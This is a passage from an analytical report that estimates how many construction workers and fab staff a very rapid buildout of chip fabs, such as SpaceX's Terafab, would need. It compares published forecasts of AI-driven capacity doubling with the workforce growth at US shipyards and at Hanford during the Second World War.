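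The US construction industry employs a little over 8 million people, so a workforce of 396,000 would be about 5 percent of the total, and 720,000 about 9 percent. Construction employment has risen by more than that in past booms, but electricians, plumbers and pipefitters would probably be harder to find. Fabs need an unusual number of them, and the country has only about 1.3 million. If half of the 396,000 worked in these trades, Terafab would employ 15 percent of the country's supply in its busiest year, while data-center builders and other chipmakers were trying to hire the same people.

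The location makes this harder because the county has fewer than 30,000 inhabitants. A workforce of 396,000 would be about thirty times as large as TSMC's crew in Phoenix, and no single county could house it, so a terawatt of capacity would almost certainly have to be divided among many sites. Several countries could then share the work, although experienced builders in South Korea and Taiwan are already busy building fabs at home.

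The first phase is a much smaller problem. If it takes 8,250 job-years and SpaceX wants to finish in about two years, it will need an average of roughly 4,100 workers and a peak of perhaps 8,000. That peak would equal more than a quarter of Grimes County's population, but the Houston area is close enough to supply many of the workers. TSMC and Samsung have both assembled larger crews.

### Jobs outside the estimate

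The most important omission is packaging. Tom's Hardware says Terafab might need tens or even hundreds of plants to join processors to memory and assemble the memory stacks, but it doesn't estimate how many people they would employ. A hundred plants with 1,000 employees each would add 100,000 people to the permanent staff, in addition to the crews needed to build the plants.

The estimate also leaves out the equipment makers' engineers who work inside the fabs. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's Fab 52 has 3,000 tool technicians in addition to its 3,000 manufacturing jobs, and at that rate Terafab's staff would double. The number looks too high for one fab, since ASML employs only about 700 people in all of Arizona, but even a few hundred per fab would add tens of thousands of people. Many more would have to make the equipment, and a shortage of machines or money could stop Terafab long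 before it ran out of workers.

Installing the chips would also take workers. Musk wants most of them in orbit, but his March plan included enough for 100 to 200 gigawatts of computing on Earth each year. Average electricity use in the United States is only about 500 gigawatts. Building data centers and power plants on that scale would require electricians and pipefitters every year, even after the last fab was finished.

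## Doubling chip capacity every few years or every year

Terafab has a fixed target, so its builders would eventually finish. Several accounts of fast AI progress instead assume that the industry keeps doubling its output. The construction workforce would then have to double just as often, unless each worker got more done. The number of workers needed depends more on the doubling time than on anything else, and published estimates of it range from about one to five years.

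### Forecasts for fabs

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared future demand for AI chips with TSMC's leading-edge capacity at the time. He projected that AI chips would require 5 to 10 percent of that capacity in 2024, about 25 percent in 2026, all of it in 2028 and four times as much in 2030.

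TSMC would have to double its capacity every three years to reach four times its 2024 level in six years, or about every 2.6 years if it also kept making as many chips for phones and other products as before. Aschenbrenner noted that TSMC had roughly doubled its capacity in the previous five years and would need to expand at least twice as fast. He thought this would take dozens of new sites, each with 100,000 wafer starts a month. A site that size is four or five fabs as counted in this report, so even two dozen sites would be about 100 fabs.

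The last two years would be the hardest. Until 2028, manufacturers can make more AI chips by using production lines that now make phone chips. After that, they would need more fabs, and by Aschenbrenner's figures capacity would have to double every year.

His early estimates have held up well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Supply Chain Constraints* found that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 percent of advanced processor output in 2025, which falls between his figures for 2024 and 2026. They also used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the main type of advanced packaging, leaving little of either to take over. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI to use about 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027, The Decoder reports. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* attributes this mainly to Nvidia moving its newest processors to 3-nanometer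 production. TSMC has other leading-edge processes, but AI companies will soon have few production lines left to take from phone makers.

In another chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would take over managing factories while people still did the physical work, and that robots would soon replace those workers. He expected the economy to grow by 30 percent a year or more, which means it would double in 2.6 years or less.

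AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes even faster growth. In its story, AI far surpasses human abilities by the end of 2027, and the United States and China then set up special economic zones where AI plans production. Displaced workers move there for high salaries, and the AI instructs them in every detail of building factories through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, but it grows faster because it can buy from the rest of the world.

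In the AI 2027 scenario, AI becomes superhuman mostly through better software, before anyone builds the new factories. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* contrasts this with a slower path that takes decades, in which AI has to automate more of the economy, including chip factories, before it can improve much further. A shortage of workers to build fabs would hardly delay software improvements, but it could delay everything that needs more chips.

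An engineer who builds AI systems at one of Samsung's US fabs expects much less in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. The estimate starts from a SEMI projection that leading-edge capacity will grow by 14 percent a year. If AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, growth would rise to about 17 or 18 percent, and capacity would double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3. The engineer says the size of this increase is a guess. The main reasons for expecting a small one are that the most important machines are slow to make and that a wafer takes months to pass through a fab, however quickly an AI analyzes the results.

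### Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, makes the most detailed argument for very fast physical growth. An "industrial explosion" is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and to go more slowly than that process. There is much less data on physical tasks than on office work, and a company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one but would need years to make millions of robots.

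They divide the process into three stages. First, people do the physical work under AI direction. Robots then gradually replace the people, until the robots can make more robots without human help. Finally, atomic-scale machines build almost anything that physics allows. Fabs built by human workers belong to the first stage, but the forecasts of yearly doubling are for the second.

To estimate how fast robots could multiply, Davidson and Hadshar assume today's machines and unlimited AI to control them. They compare the value that US manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its buildings and equipment. In 2022 these were $2.6 trillion and $5.4 trillion (the paper misprints both as billions), so the sector would need about two years to produce as much capital as it uses:

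*$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year = 2.1 years*

They think that AI control could make this two to four times faster, which gives a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US laborer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as well as the best people do, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because a boom would require building new factories quickly. They then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the office workers whose pay is part of a robot's price. Elsewhere in the appendix they write "a few years", so the estimate is less precise than the agreement between the two methods suggests.

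Growth would then accelerate. In other industries, costs have typically halved after production doubled one to ten times, and Davidson and Hadshar guess one to five doublings for robots. If robots cost half as much to make, they can multiply twice as fast. If doubling the number of robots took a year at first, and became twice as fast after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. Davidson and Hadshar put the shortest possible doubling time at days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats.

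They warn that factories and other equipment might not become cheaper as fast as robots, and could limit overall growth. Fabs are an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck. US chipmakers invested about six times as much per employee in 2022 as manufacturers in general, so the manufacturing average is probably too optimistic for fabs. Fabs also produce only chips and depend on other industries for their buildings and machines, whereas robots can help build the next robot factory.

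Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar doubling time using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Growth would be slower during the transition to full automation. Binder expects electricity generation, for example, to take about four years to double the first time. He also expects investors to outbid everyone else for construction workers early on, so more people might work in factories during the boom.

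Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Output of robotic arms, at 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think humanoid production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. In the *AI 2027* scenario, production reaches 12 million a year two years earlier, but that figure includes robots of every kind and depends on superhuman management. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary managers and workers.

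| Forecast | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI's projection, cited by the Samsung engineer | Leading-edge chip capacity | 5.3 years |
| The Samsung engineer's estimate with AI doing all office work | Leading-edge chip capacity | 4.1 to 4.5 years |
| Aschenbrenner | TSMC's leading-edge capacity, 2024 to 2030 | 2.6 to 3 years |
| Binder | Physical output of a fully automated economy | 1 to 2 years |
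| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots | About 1 year |
| AI 2027 | The robot economy in late 2028 | About 1 year |

The fastest estimates are for robots or whole economies, so they imply yearly doubling for fabs only if chip output has to grow as fast as everything else. Production has grown that fast in wartime. According to Denain and Rivière, US fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8 a year during it. But much of that growth came from converting car factories, which can't become leading-edge fabs.

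### How many builders each doubling time requires

If a fab takes three years to build, every fab that will open in the next three years must already be under construction. The number under construction is therefore the number of fabs the industry will have in three years, minus the number it has now. With a build time of *T* years and a doubling time of *d* years, that gives:

*Fabs under construction = existing fabs × (2^(T/d) − 1)*

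When capacity doubles every three years and each fab takes three years, the industry needs one fab under construction for every fab in operation.

Tom's Hardware counts 35 to 50 modules at TSMC and about three dozen at the big memory companies, which suggests a world total of roughly 80. This total includes some older TSMC modules and leaves out Intel's fabs and Samsung's processor fabs. TSMC's chief executive says a fab takes two to three years to build, according to the article *Silicon ceiling*. The table uses three years and an average of 2,750 workers per site, the lower of the two labor estimates for Terafab.

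| Doubling time | Fabs under construction now | Construction workers now | Construction workers three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 41 | 113,000 | 172,000 |
| 3 years | 80 | 220,000 | 440,000 |
| 2 years | 146 | 402,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1 year | 560 | 1.5 million | 12.3 million |

The five-year row is close to the current trend, so it can be compared with real crews. TSMC's site in Arizona, Samsung's P5 and SK hynix's first phase at Yongin together have about 37,000 to 45,000 builders, if the Yongin crew is as large as the city expected. The row's world total of 113,000 therefore looks reasonable or slightly low. If each site had 5,000 workers, the upper end of the range in Arizona, the four totals would be about 206,000, 400,000, 731,000 and 2.8 million.

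Doubling chip capacity every two years would take about three and a half times as many builders as the current trend does, and doubling it every year would take nearly fourteen times as many. The first extra fabs would open only after three years, so until then the industry would be paying a far larger workforce without making any extra chips.

The 12.3 million workers would outnumber the entire US construction workforce by 50%, though they could come from anywhere in the world. This is also a very extreme case, in which they would be building an industry of more than 5,000 fabs, 64 times today's number.

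A takeoff-scale buildout, as defined here, could stop at ten times today's capacity. If capacity doubled every three years, reaching that level would take a decade. Companies would start the last fabs in the seventh year, when 1.1 million builders would be working on about 400 fabs. If capacity doubled every year, the same expansion would take a little over three years, with 1.9 million builders working on 700 fabs at once. The faster schedule would need less than twice as many builders at its peak, but it would need them within months rather than seven years.

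### Permanent staff and trainees

At 2,000 people per fab, today's 80 fabs would employ 160,000. Builders would outnumber these permanent employees only if capacity doubled in less than about four years. If it doubled every year, there would be almost ten builders for every permanent employee.

The same formula gives the number of trainees. If a process engineer needs two years of training, the engineers for every fab opening in the next two years must already be in training.

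| Doubling time | Permanent staff in three years | Trainees per 100 trained staff, one year of training | Trainees per 100 trained staff, two years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 243,000 | 15 | 32 |
| 3 years | 320,000 | 26 | 59 |
| 2 years | 453,000 | 41 | 100 |
| 1 year | 1.3 million | 100 | 300 |

Companies could probably manage the numbers in the first two rows. With yearly doubling, each experienced engineer would have three trainees while also helping to run a fab, and many of those engineers would have finished their own training less than a year before. For permanent staff, the lack of teachers may be a bigger problem than finding recruits.

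### Faster construction and gradual gains in productivity

If chip capacity keeps doubling, building each fab faster reduces the number of workers needed, because crews can start later on the fabs for a much larger future industry. At a steady pace of construction, it saves no workers. If the build time fell from three years to two and each fab still took 8,250 job-years, the workforce for yearly doubling would fall from 1.5 million to 990,000. For doubling every five years, it would fall only from 113,000 to 105,000.

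This does not change how fast the workforce has to grow. With yearly doubling, the industry would still need 1.5 million builders about eight months later.

Ordinary productivity gains help even less when capacity grows quickly. If contractors cut the labor in each fab by 5 percent a year, the 12.3 million builders in the table would fall to 10.5 million. If they cut it by 20 percent each time capacity doubled, the total would be 6.3 million. To keep the workforce constant, they would have to halve the labor per fab every time capacity doubled.

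### Could AI direction make workers ten times as productive?

Davidson and Hadshar propose a way to get a much larger gain before robots do any of the work. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and advise each one in real time. The AI would also look for ways to improve the whole process and adjust everyone's plans as the work went on. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 suggested that even unskilled workers could do construction tasks if AI coached them by phone.

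Davidson and Hadshar estimate the effect on total physical output by multiplying three factors:

*2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10*

The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* says the gain could come within a few years. Its evidence is differences between existing workers and between existing firms, not trials of AI guidance.

The last factor represents office workers who lose their jobs to AI and take up manual work, rather than a gain in productivity. Only the first two, a factor of six together, would reduce the number of builders each fab needs.

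The estimate for better workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. If performance follows a normal distribution, about one worker in 740 is that good. AI would have to bring everyone up to that level, or raise the best workers well above it.

AI could clearly help workers on a fab site. A very large fab needs about 100,000 connections to its tools, and an electrician who arrives before the pipefitters have finished wastes part of the day. AI could track every connection and send people where they can work. It could also tell an apprentice which fitting to use and check the result. But welders would still need long practice to develop their manual skill.

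AI supervision might help most by letting contractors hire more apprentices for each qualified worker. If apprentices make up 30 percent of a crew, 700 qualified workers can support a crew of 1,000. If AI checked apprentices' work well enough to raise their share to 70 percent, the same 700 could support a crew of about 2,300. Each worker might produce no more than before, but the shortage of qualified people would be much less severe. Licensing rules and safety inspectors might not allow that many apprentices, especially on toxic gas lines.

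The factor of three for better-run firms is harder to apply to fabs. Davidson and Hadshar cite three studies of productivity differences between firms, which imply that moving an average firm up by two standard deviations, to about the 98th percentile, would multiply its productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. But TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, which account for much of the world's leading-edge capacity, probably already run their fabs about as well as anyone knows how, so they would have little to gain by catching up.

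If 80 percent of a fab's chips already work, perfect management of the production process would produce only 25 percent more good chips from the same wafers, because every chip would then work. A new fab with poor yields could gain more.

Construction leaves more room for improvement. American builders take nearly twice as long to build a fab as Taiwanese ones, so they could improve a lot just by catching up. Builders in Taiwan and South Korea have no faster builders to copy. Davidson and Hadshar point out that AI might still find methods better than any in use today, but we can't estimate how much better from the differences between existing firms.

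Multiplying the two factors also counts some of the gain twice, since productive firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. To estimate how much AI control would speed up robot production, Davidson and Hadshar use a factor of two to four rather than six, because new factories are hard to build quickly. In fab construction, if workers became 1.6 to 1.9 times as productive and contractors perhaps 1.2 to 1.5 times, each worker would get two to three times as much done.

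A one-time gain, however large, offsets only a fixed number of doublings. The table shows how long it would take for the industry to need as many builders as it did before the gain.

| Gain in output per worker | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 3 years | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years | 7.9 years |
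| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.2 years | 7.8 years | 13 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years | 17 years |

Even if today's roughly 113,000 builders all became ten times as productive overnight, they could do the work of 1.1 million, which is less than doubling chip capacity every year would require from the start. They could sustain a doubling every two years for about three years before contractors had to hire more. With a threefold gain, they could sustain a doubling every three years for about two years.

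The estimate for additional manual workers, by contrast, may be much too low for fabs. Davidson and Hadshar apply a factor of two to the whole economy, but fab builders are a tiny part of it. Fab contractors could increase their crews tenfold and still need only about a million people worldwide, many of whom could come from other construction work. But the contractors would have to compete for these workers with everyone else building factories, power plants and data centers in the same boom.

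### Desk work, repairs and robots

Engineers' desk work is probably the fab labor closest to being automated. The Samsung engineer expects AI to do the computer-based work of process, equipment and yield engineers a hundred to a thousand times faster. If AI did all the work of scientists and engineers, who make up 39 percent of US fab staff, a fab with 2,000 employees would need about 1,220. After three years of yearly doubling, the permanent staff would be about 780,000 instead of 1.3 million. The actual reduction would be smaller, because engineers also inspect machines and run trials in the cleanroom.

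Engineers also take the longest to train. Pipefitters and electricians would be the next slowest. Fab technicians would be easier to find, since entry-level courses can last eight to ten weeks. The Samsung engineer doesn't consider technicians a serious obstacle and thinks AI could help train them. This view is convincing for routine maintenance, but much less so for the most complex machines.

Robots may take over this manual work later than most other kinds. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, from a series by Binder, classifies the tasks needed to run a self-sustaining industrial economy. More than half are unnecessary or can be done remotely, and about a third require movement and manual dexterity. Excavation, foundations and the building's shell look fairly easy to automate, because the work is coarse and machines already do much of it. Installation, maintenance and repair are harder,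 and the article puts fitting out fabs in this group. Workers often have to handle stiff cables or tighten connectors they can feel but not see.

Binder argues that a few such tasks would not stop growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, since everyone else could switch to the remaining task. For fabs, the limit depends on how much of the construction labor is fitting-out. If fitting-out took half of all construction hours and robots could do none of it, the same crew could build only twice as many fabs. Contractors can reduce that share by assembling more of the piping and wiring in factories and by designing connections that a machine can join.

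Building the robots would take relatively few workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers, roughly as many as it takes to build 15 fabs, and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. In China, such a factory takes as little as six to nine months to build. Suppliers would also have to expand, since they now make enough precision gears for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Even so, a boom could produce millions of robots before many of its new fabs opened. How long fabs kept needing large human crews would then depend on whether those robots could connect pipes and cables.

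## US shipyards in the Second World War: a large workforce trained in three years

During the Second World War, the workforce of American shipyards grew about as fast as fab construction crews would have to grow if chip capacity doubled every year. It rose from 168,000 people in June 1940, when the government's defense program began, to 1.72 million in December 1943, and most of the new workers had never built a ship.

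### Employment from 1940 to 1943

The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*, published in 1945. They cover construction and repair at private and Navy yards.

| Date | Shipyard workers | Growth factor over the year |
|---|---|---|
| December 1939 | 138,500 | |
| December 1940 | 242,300 | 1.75 |
| December 1941 | 556,100 | 2.30 |
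| December 1942 | 1,406,400 | 2.53 |
| December 1943 (peak) | 1,722,500 | 1.22 |

From June 1940 to its peak, shipyard employment grew by an average factor of 1.94 a year. If the number of workers building fabs, now roughly 113,000, grew at that rate, it would reach the 402,000 needed to begin doubling chip capacity every two years in about two years. It would take nearly four years to reach the 1.5 million needed to begin doubling capacity every year.

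The average workweek at private yards also rose, from 39 hours in June 1940 to 47 in December 1943, so total hours grew about twelvefold while employment grew tenfold.

Much of the growth was in places with few shipbuilders. In January 1940, 78 percent of shipyard workers were on the Atlantic coast. By mid-1943, employment on the Pacific coast had grown 32-fold. The yards around San Francisco employed about 242,000 people at their peak, three-fifths of the builders Terafab would need in the busiest year of a five-year schedule. Panama City, a small town in Florida, had practically no shipyard workers in December 1941 and 15,600 two years later, slightly more than TSMC's construction crew in Phoenix. So a rural site like Grimes County could probably attract enough people for a few fabs.

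Aircraft manufacturing grew even faster, from at most 100,000 workers in January 1940 to 2.1 million in November 1943, a factor of at least 2.2 a year, according to *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson, 1944). But the 2.1 million includes people at subcontractors, and car companies managed half of the workers in engine plants at their peak. Many of these people stayed with the same employer and changed what they made. Monthly airframe output per worker rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944.

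### How beginners built ships

The yards could use so many beginners because the government kept ordering the same ship, and a worker who had learned to make one joint could make it again on the next ship. The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel with a steam engine and only essential equipment. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of the standard version, the longest production run of any ship design.

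*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) describes how most yards worked. Steel entered on the inland side and passed through a large prefabrication area, where crews made whole sections of the ship. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the ways, the berths where workers assembled the hull. After the launch, other crews finished the ship at a nearby dock, and work on a new ship usually began in the empty berth within a day.

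Welding replaced most of the riveting. A Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welders did about a third of the direct labor. Prefabrication made their work easier, since crews could position the plates for easy welding or for an automatic machine. A beginner who could weld flat plates on the ground was useful long before learning to weld overhead inside a hull.

Training for such jobs can be very short. Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine, still qualifies new welders in two basic methods after three weeks. Few wartime workers went through a traditional apprenticeship. In June 1943 apprentices and learners made up 5 percent of the workforce at private yards, while 57 percent had the title of craftsman. The title was a poor guide to skill. On the Pacific coast, where the main union contract had a single grade of craftsman, 49 percent of workers were "first class", compared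 with 20 percent on the Atlantic coast.

Employers in other industries split up trades in a similar way. Training Within Industry's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant* describes how the Wright Corporation prepared to hire 10,000 people. Wright divided skilled jobs into separate production operations, worked out how to teach each one, and forecast how many operators it would need at every stage until the plant was full. Recruits learned to operate machines before they started work and kept training on the job. Wright also kept apprenticeships because it needed some workers who knew a whole trade.

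Training Within Industry, a federal program that began in August 1940, taught supervisors how to train and manage workers. Its three courses covered teaching a job, working with people and improving production methods. The teaching method came from a 1917 program, when the government wanted ten times as many shipyard workers for the First World War. An instructor showed the task, explained it, had the learner do it and checked the result.

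*The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2021) measures the program's effects on the 11,575 firms that applied. Nearly half received no training because there were too few instructors, and each instructor taught only one course in one small area. Chance therefore largely determined which firms missed out. Productivity at trained firms was 6 percent higher than at untrained ones within a year, and 27 percent higher after ten years.

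That is a worthwhile gain for a short course, but it is far below the factor of three that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better-run firms. The courses might have helped a new yard full of beginners more than the average company that applied, which was large and established. Even so, better supervision can explain only a small part of the change in the shipyards' output per worker.

### Labor hours per Liberty ship

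The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated how many hours of labor went into each of the first 2,404 Liberty ships. It averaged the hours by each ship's place in its yard's order of delivery.

| Ships in order of delivery | Yards that built that many | Average labor hours per ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 16 | 1,310,000 |
| 41 to 50 | 13 | 661,000 |
| 91 to 100 | 9 | 540,000 |
| 191 to 200 | 4 | 396,000 |
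| 291 to 300 | 4 | 384,000 |

The 71 percent fall from the first row to the last somewhat overstates the improvement, because the last row leaves out the slower yards. The four yards that built 300 ships averaged 1,043,000 hours per ship for their first ten, so their hours per ship fell by 63 percent. Almost all of that fall came in the first 200 ships.

Searle found in 1945 that labor hours per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent each time a yard doubled the number of ships it had built. If fab builders cut their hours by 20 percent with every doubling of capacity, near the top of that range, they would still need 6.3 million workers after three years of yearly doubling.

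They would also have less opportunity to practice. A very large fab takes 30 to 40 million work-hours, enough to build 50 to 66 average Liberty ships. A shipyard could try a new method on next month's ship, while a fab contractor might wait a year or more for the next building. Workers would still get plenty of repetition within each fab, which has 100,000 tool connections.

### The dispute over the cause

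Economists long treated the Liberty ship as the standard example of learning by doing, the idea that producers improve simply because they have made more of something. In 1965 Rapping estimated the effect with this formula:

*Monthly output = A × e^(λt) × ways^α × labor hours^β × past output^γ*

*A* is a constant, *λ* allows for steady improvement over time *t*, and *γ* measures learning from the yard's past output. Rapping found that each doubling of past output raised current output by 11 to 34 percent with the same number of shipbuilding ways and hours of labor.

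Thompson objects that the number of ways is a poor measure of a yard's equipment. At Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, only a third of the roughly $27 million spent on facilities was part of the original plan. Later spending paid for bigger cranes, more prefabrication buildings and automatic welding. Counting only the ways would attribute the benefits of these investments to experience.

Thompson argues that new orders prompted the spending on equipment at Calship. On January 16, 1942, for example, Calship won a contract for another 109 ships, and the government approved $2.8 million for facilities there the same day. If managers had instead asked for the equipment because experience had shown them what they needed, it would be a product of learning.

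Measuring from the first ships also makes the improvement look larger than it was. Calship started building ships before its yard was finished, so workers had to do by hand what cranes and workshops did later. Thompson suggested that low productivity on the first dozen or so ships at each yard might explain half of the improvement during the war. After excluding Calship's first twenty ships, he concluded that extra equipment accounted for most of the remaining gain, and that lower quality, longer use of the equipment each week and changes in employment explained nearly everything else.

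The published version of the study, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001), is more cautious. It reports that the estimated rate of learning depends on whether the calculation includes the new data on equipment, and that yards achieved part of the productivity gain by lowering quality. This weaker claim is easier to defend because spending on equipment and past output rose so closely together at Calship (a correlation of 0.91) that their effects are hard to separate statistically. Some of the spending probably also reflected experience, since a senior official traveled from yard to yard passing on good ideas.

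If Thompson is right, fab contractors could not rely on practice alone to make beginners much more productive, and would first need to invest in workshops and welding machines. They could easily afford this if the costs were similar to those of the shipyards. Calship cost $27 million, about the price of ten Liberty ships, and the yard built 336.

### Cracked hulls, turnover and absence

On January 16, 1943, the tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two in calm water at its dock in Oregon, a day after it was completed. By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered fractures that sank or endangered them, and another 291 had less serious fractures. Together, these ships made up 15 percent of the fleet.

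Poor welding was one of the main causes. Some yards paid bonuses for fast work, and a few welders filled grooves with loose pieces of metal and covered them with a thin weld. At Calship, some unskilled welders had skilled friends take their qualifying tests. In early 1942, the agency that coordinated safety inspections had told yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than making them fully durable.

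Ships built with less labor were more likely to crack. Thompson estimated that, for ships started before the design changes of spring 1943, the risk rose from about zero to nearly a third as direct labor per ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000. The new designs reduced the risk to about a tenth without adding labor, so the yards could have avoided most of the fractures and still built ships quickly. Thompson found that lower quality explained only a small part of the productivity gain, because repairing a cracked ship took far fewer hours than building a new one.

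Keeping workers was harder than training them. For every 100 people employed at private yards in 1943, 78 quit, 19 were dismissed and 14 left for the armed forces. The Bureau's monthly hiring rates imply about 3.1 million hires in 1942 and 1943 for a net gain of a million workers, or about three hires for each added job. This estimate is rough, and it counts people again if they moved to another yard.

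Absence reduced the labor supply further. Workers missed about 8 or 9 percent of their scheduled hours in 1943, most often because of illness, housing, transportation, personal business or bad weather. Builders who sent a hundred thousand people to a rural fab site could expect the same problems unless they built housing and ran buses.

High turnover seems to have done little lasting damage to productivity. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) estimated that yards lost much less of their know-how than earlier studies had reported, and possibly none. One likely reason is that much of the know-how was in the yard's layout, equipment and procedures, so a replacement needed to learn only one job.

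### Labor supply and government support

The yards could recruit from a large pool of unemployed workers. Shipyard employment had fallen to 49,000 in 1933, and by official estimates about one American worker in seven was still unemployed in 1940. Women's share of wage earners in private yards rose from half a percent in March 1942 to 10 percent by the end of 1943. Average hourly pay rose by half between June 1940 and December 1943.

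Today's shipyards are short of welders and pipefitters, according to NSRP (2023), a US shipbuilding research program. A critic of the industry told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that industrial workers refuse shipyard jobs because the work is more dangerous than ordinary construction and pays no better. Fab builders could offer better pay and conditions, but they would still recruit mostly people who already have jobs. If AI displaced millions of office workers, more workers could be available than in 1940, although few of those displaced would have done manual work.

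The government also guaranteed demand by ordering the ships, and it paid for new facilities, so Calship could add cranes without worrying about a slump. Pacific coast employers and unions agreed to limit workers' movement between yards, and federal boards controlled wages. Fab companies could not agree to such limits in peacetime without breaking competition law. But private yards also lost workers to the armed forces, 16 for every 100 they employed in 1942.

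### Which fab jobs beginners could do

Shipyard methods would work best for the parts of fab construction that contractors can move into a workshop. One beginner could cut pipes to length, another could attach brackets and a third could operate an automatic welding machine, while an experienced pipefitter inspected the finished rack. Contractors could divide electrical work similarly, with beginners mounting cable trays and pulling cables, and electricians doing the final connections and tests.

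Some permanent jobs could also be narrower. A technician could learn in a few weeks to replace worn parts on a single model of machine, which is practical in a fab with dozens of that model. The fab would still need technicians who can repair many kinds of machine to deal with unusual faults.

Connecting tools inside the finished building is harder to split up. The connections differ from machine to machine, and several trades have to work in the right order in a small space. The crew also moves around the building, as pipefitters and electricians did at the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford, instead of staying at one station. High-purity gas lines are usually stainless steel, and Bath Iron Works reserves its courses on welding stainless steel for experienced welders. Those courses last only one to five weeks, so a good welder from another industry could learn fairly quickly, but a beginner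 could not.

Mistakes would also do much more damage. A cracked Liberty ship could often return to service after repairs, but a bad weld in a fab might leak toxic gas or contaminate thousands of wafers before anyone found it. Contractors could let beginners make more of these welds if machines or experienced workers tested every one, but they might then run short of inspectors instead of welders.

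Canadian shipbuilders kept their most complicated work separate. According to *Shipyard Workers in BC, 1939-1945*, British Columbia had few craftsmen and could not quickly train more, so one yard concentrated on warships while the others built identical freighters. A chipmaker could likewise reserve its most experienced people for starting up new fabs and assign beginners to the work that is the same every time.

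Process engineering is the clearest case of a job that managers could not divide into narrow tasks in advance. When chips come out faulty, the engineer has to find which of hundreds of steps caused the problem, and until then nobody knows what work is needed. The same is true of complex repairs on extreme-ultraviolet machines, for which ASML said a novice needed 18 months of training. A shipyard that lost a welder after eight months had to repeat only a few weeks of training. The same turnover would do far more harm in a fab, because an engineer would not have finished learning the job by then.

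## Hanford, 1943 to 1945: pipefitters and electricians for a new kind of plant

Wartime shipyards could use beginners because they built the same ship repeatedly. The chemical company DuPont built the Hanford Engineer Works in Washington State for the US government, to make plutonium for atomic bombs. This plant was much more like a chip fab. It needed precise piping and welding, and nobody had built a plant of this kind at full size. The site was also remote, and most people in the district lived by sheep ranching and farming, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

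The plant had three nuclear reactors, three chemical processing facilities and a factory for uranium fuel, according to the National Park Service. The official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that ran the atomic bomb project, dates construction from March 1943 to March 1945. Crews marked out the first reactor building in October 1943 and finished that reactor's whole area 11 months later.

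Each reactor was a stack of graphite blocks, placed to within 0.005 inches, with 2,004 aluminum tubes running through it. Filtered air at slightly raised pressure kept dirt out of the building, as in a fab's cleanroom. Materials came in through air locks, and workers in special uniforms vacuumed each layer of graphite before laying the next. The average tradesman was not skilled enough for this work. Managers could add people only on extra shifts, because the space was too small for more to work at once.

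### From an empty site to 45,000 workers

The construction workforce peaked at about 45,000 on June 21, 1944, some 15 months after work began, an average gain of 3,000 workers a month. TSMC took more than five years to gather 12,000 to 15,000 builders in Phoenix. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Hanford Construction Camp* gives a range of 45,000 to 53,000 for Hanford's peak, perhaps because some sources count everyone in the workers' camp, whose population, including families, peaked at 51,000.

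The number of carpenters peaked at 5,250 in early April 1944, followed by laborers and concrete workers in late June and mechanical workers in July. Pipefitters were scarcest that summer. Fab construction follows much the same order, with the building first and the pipes later.

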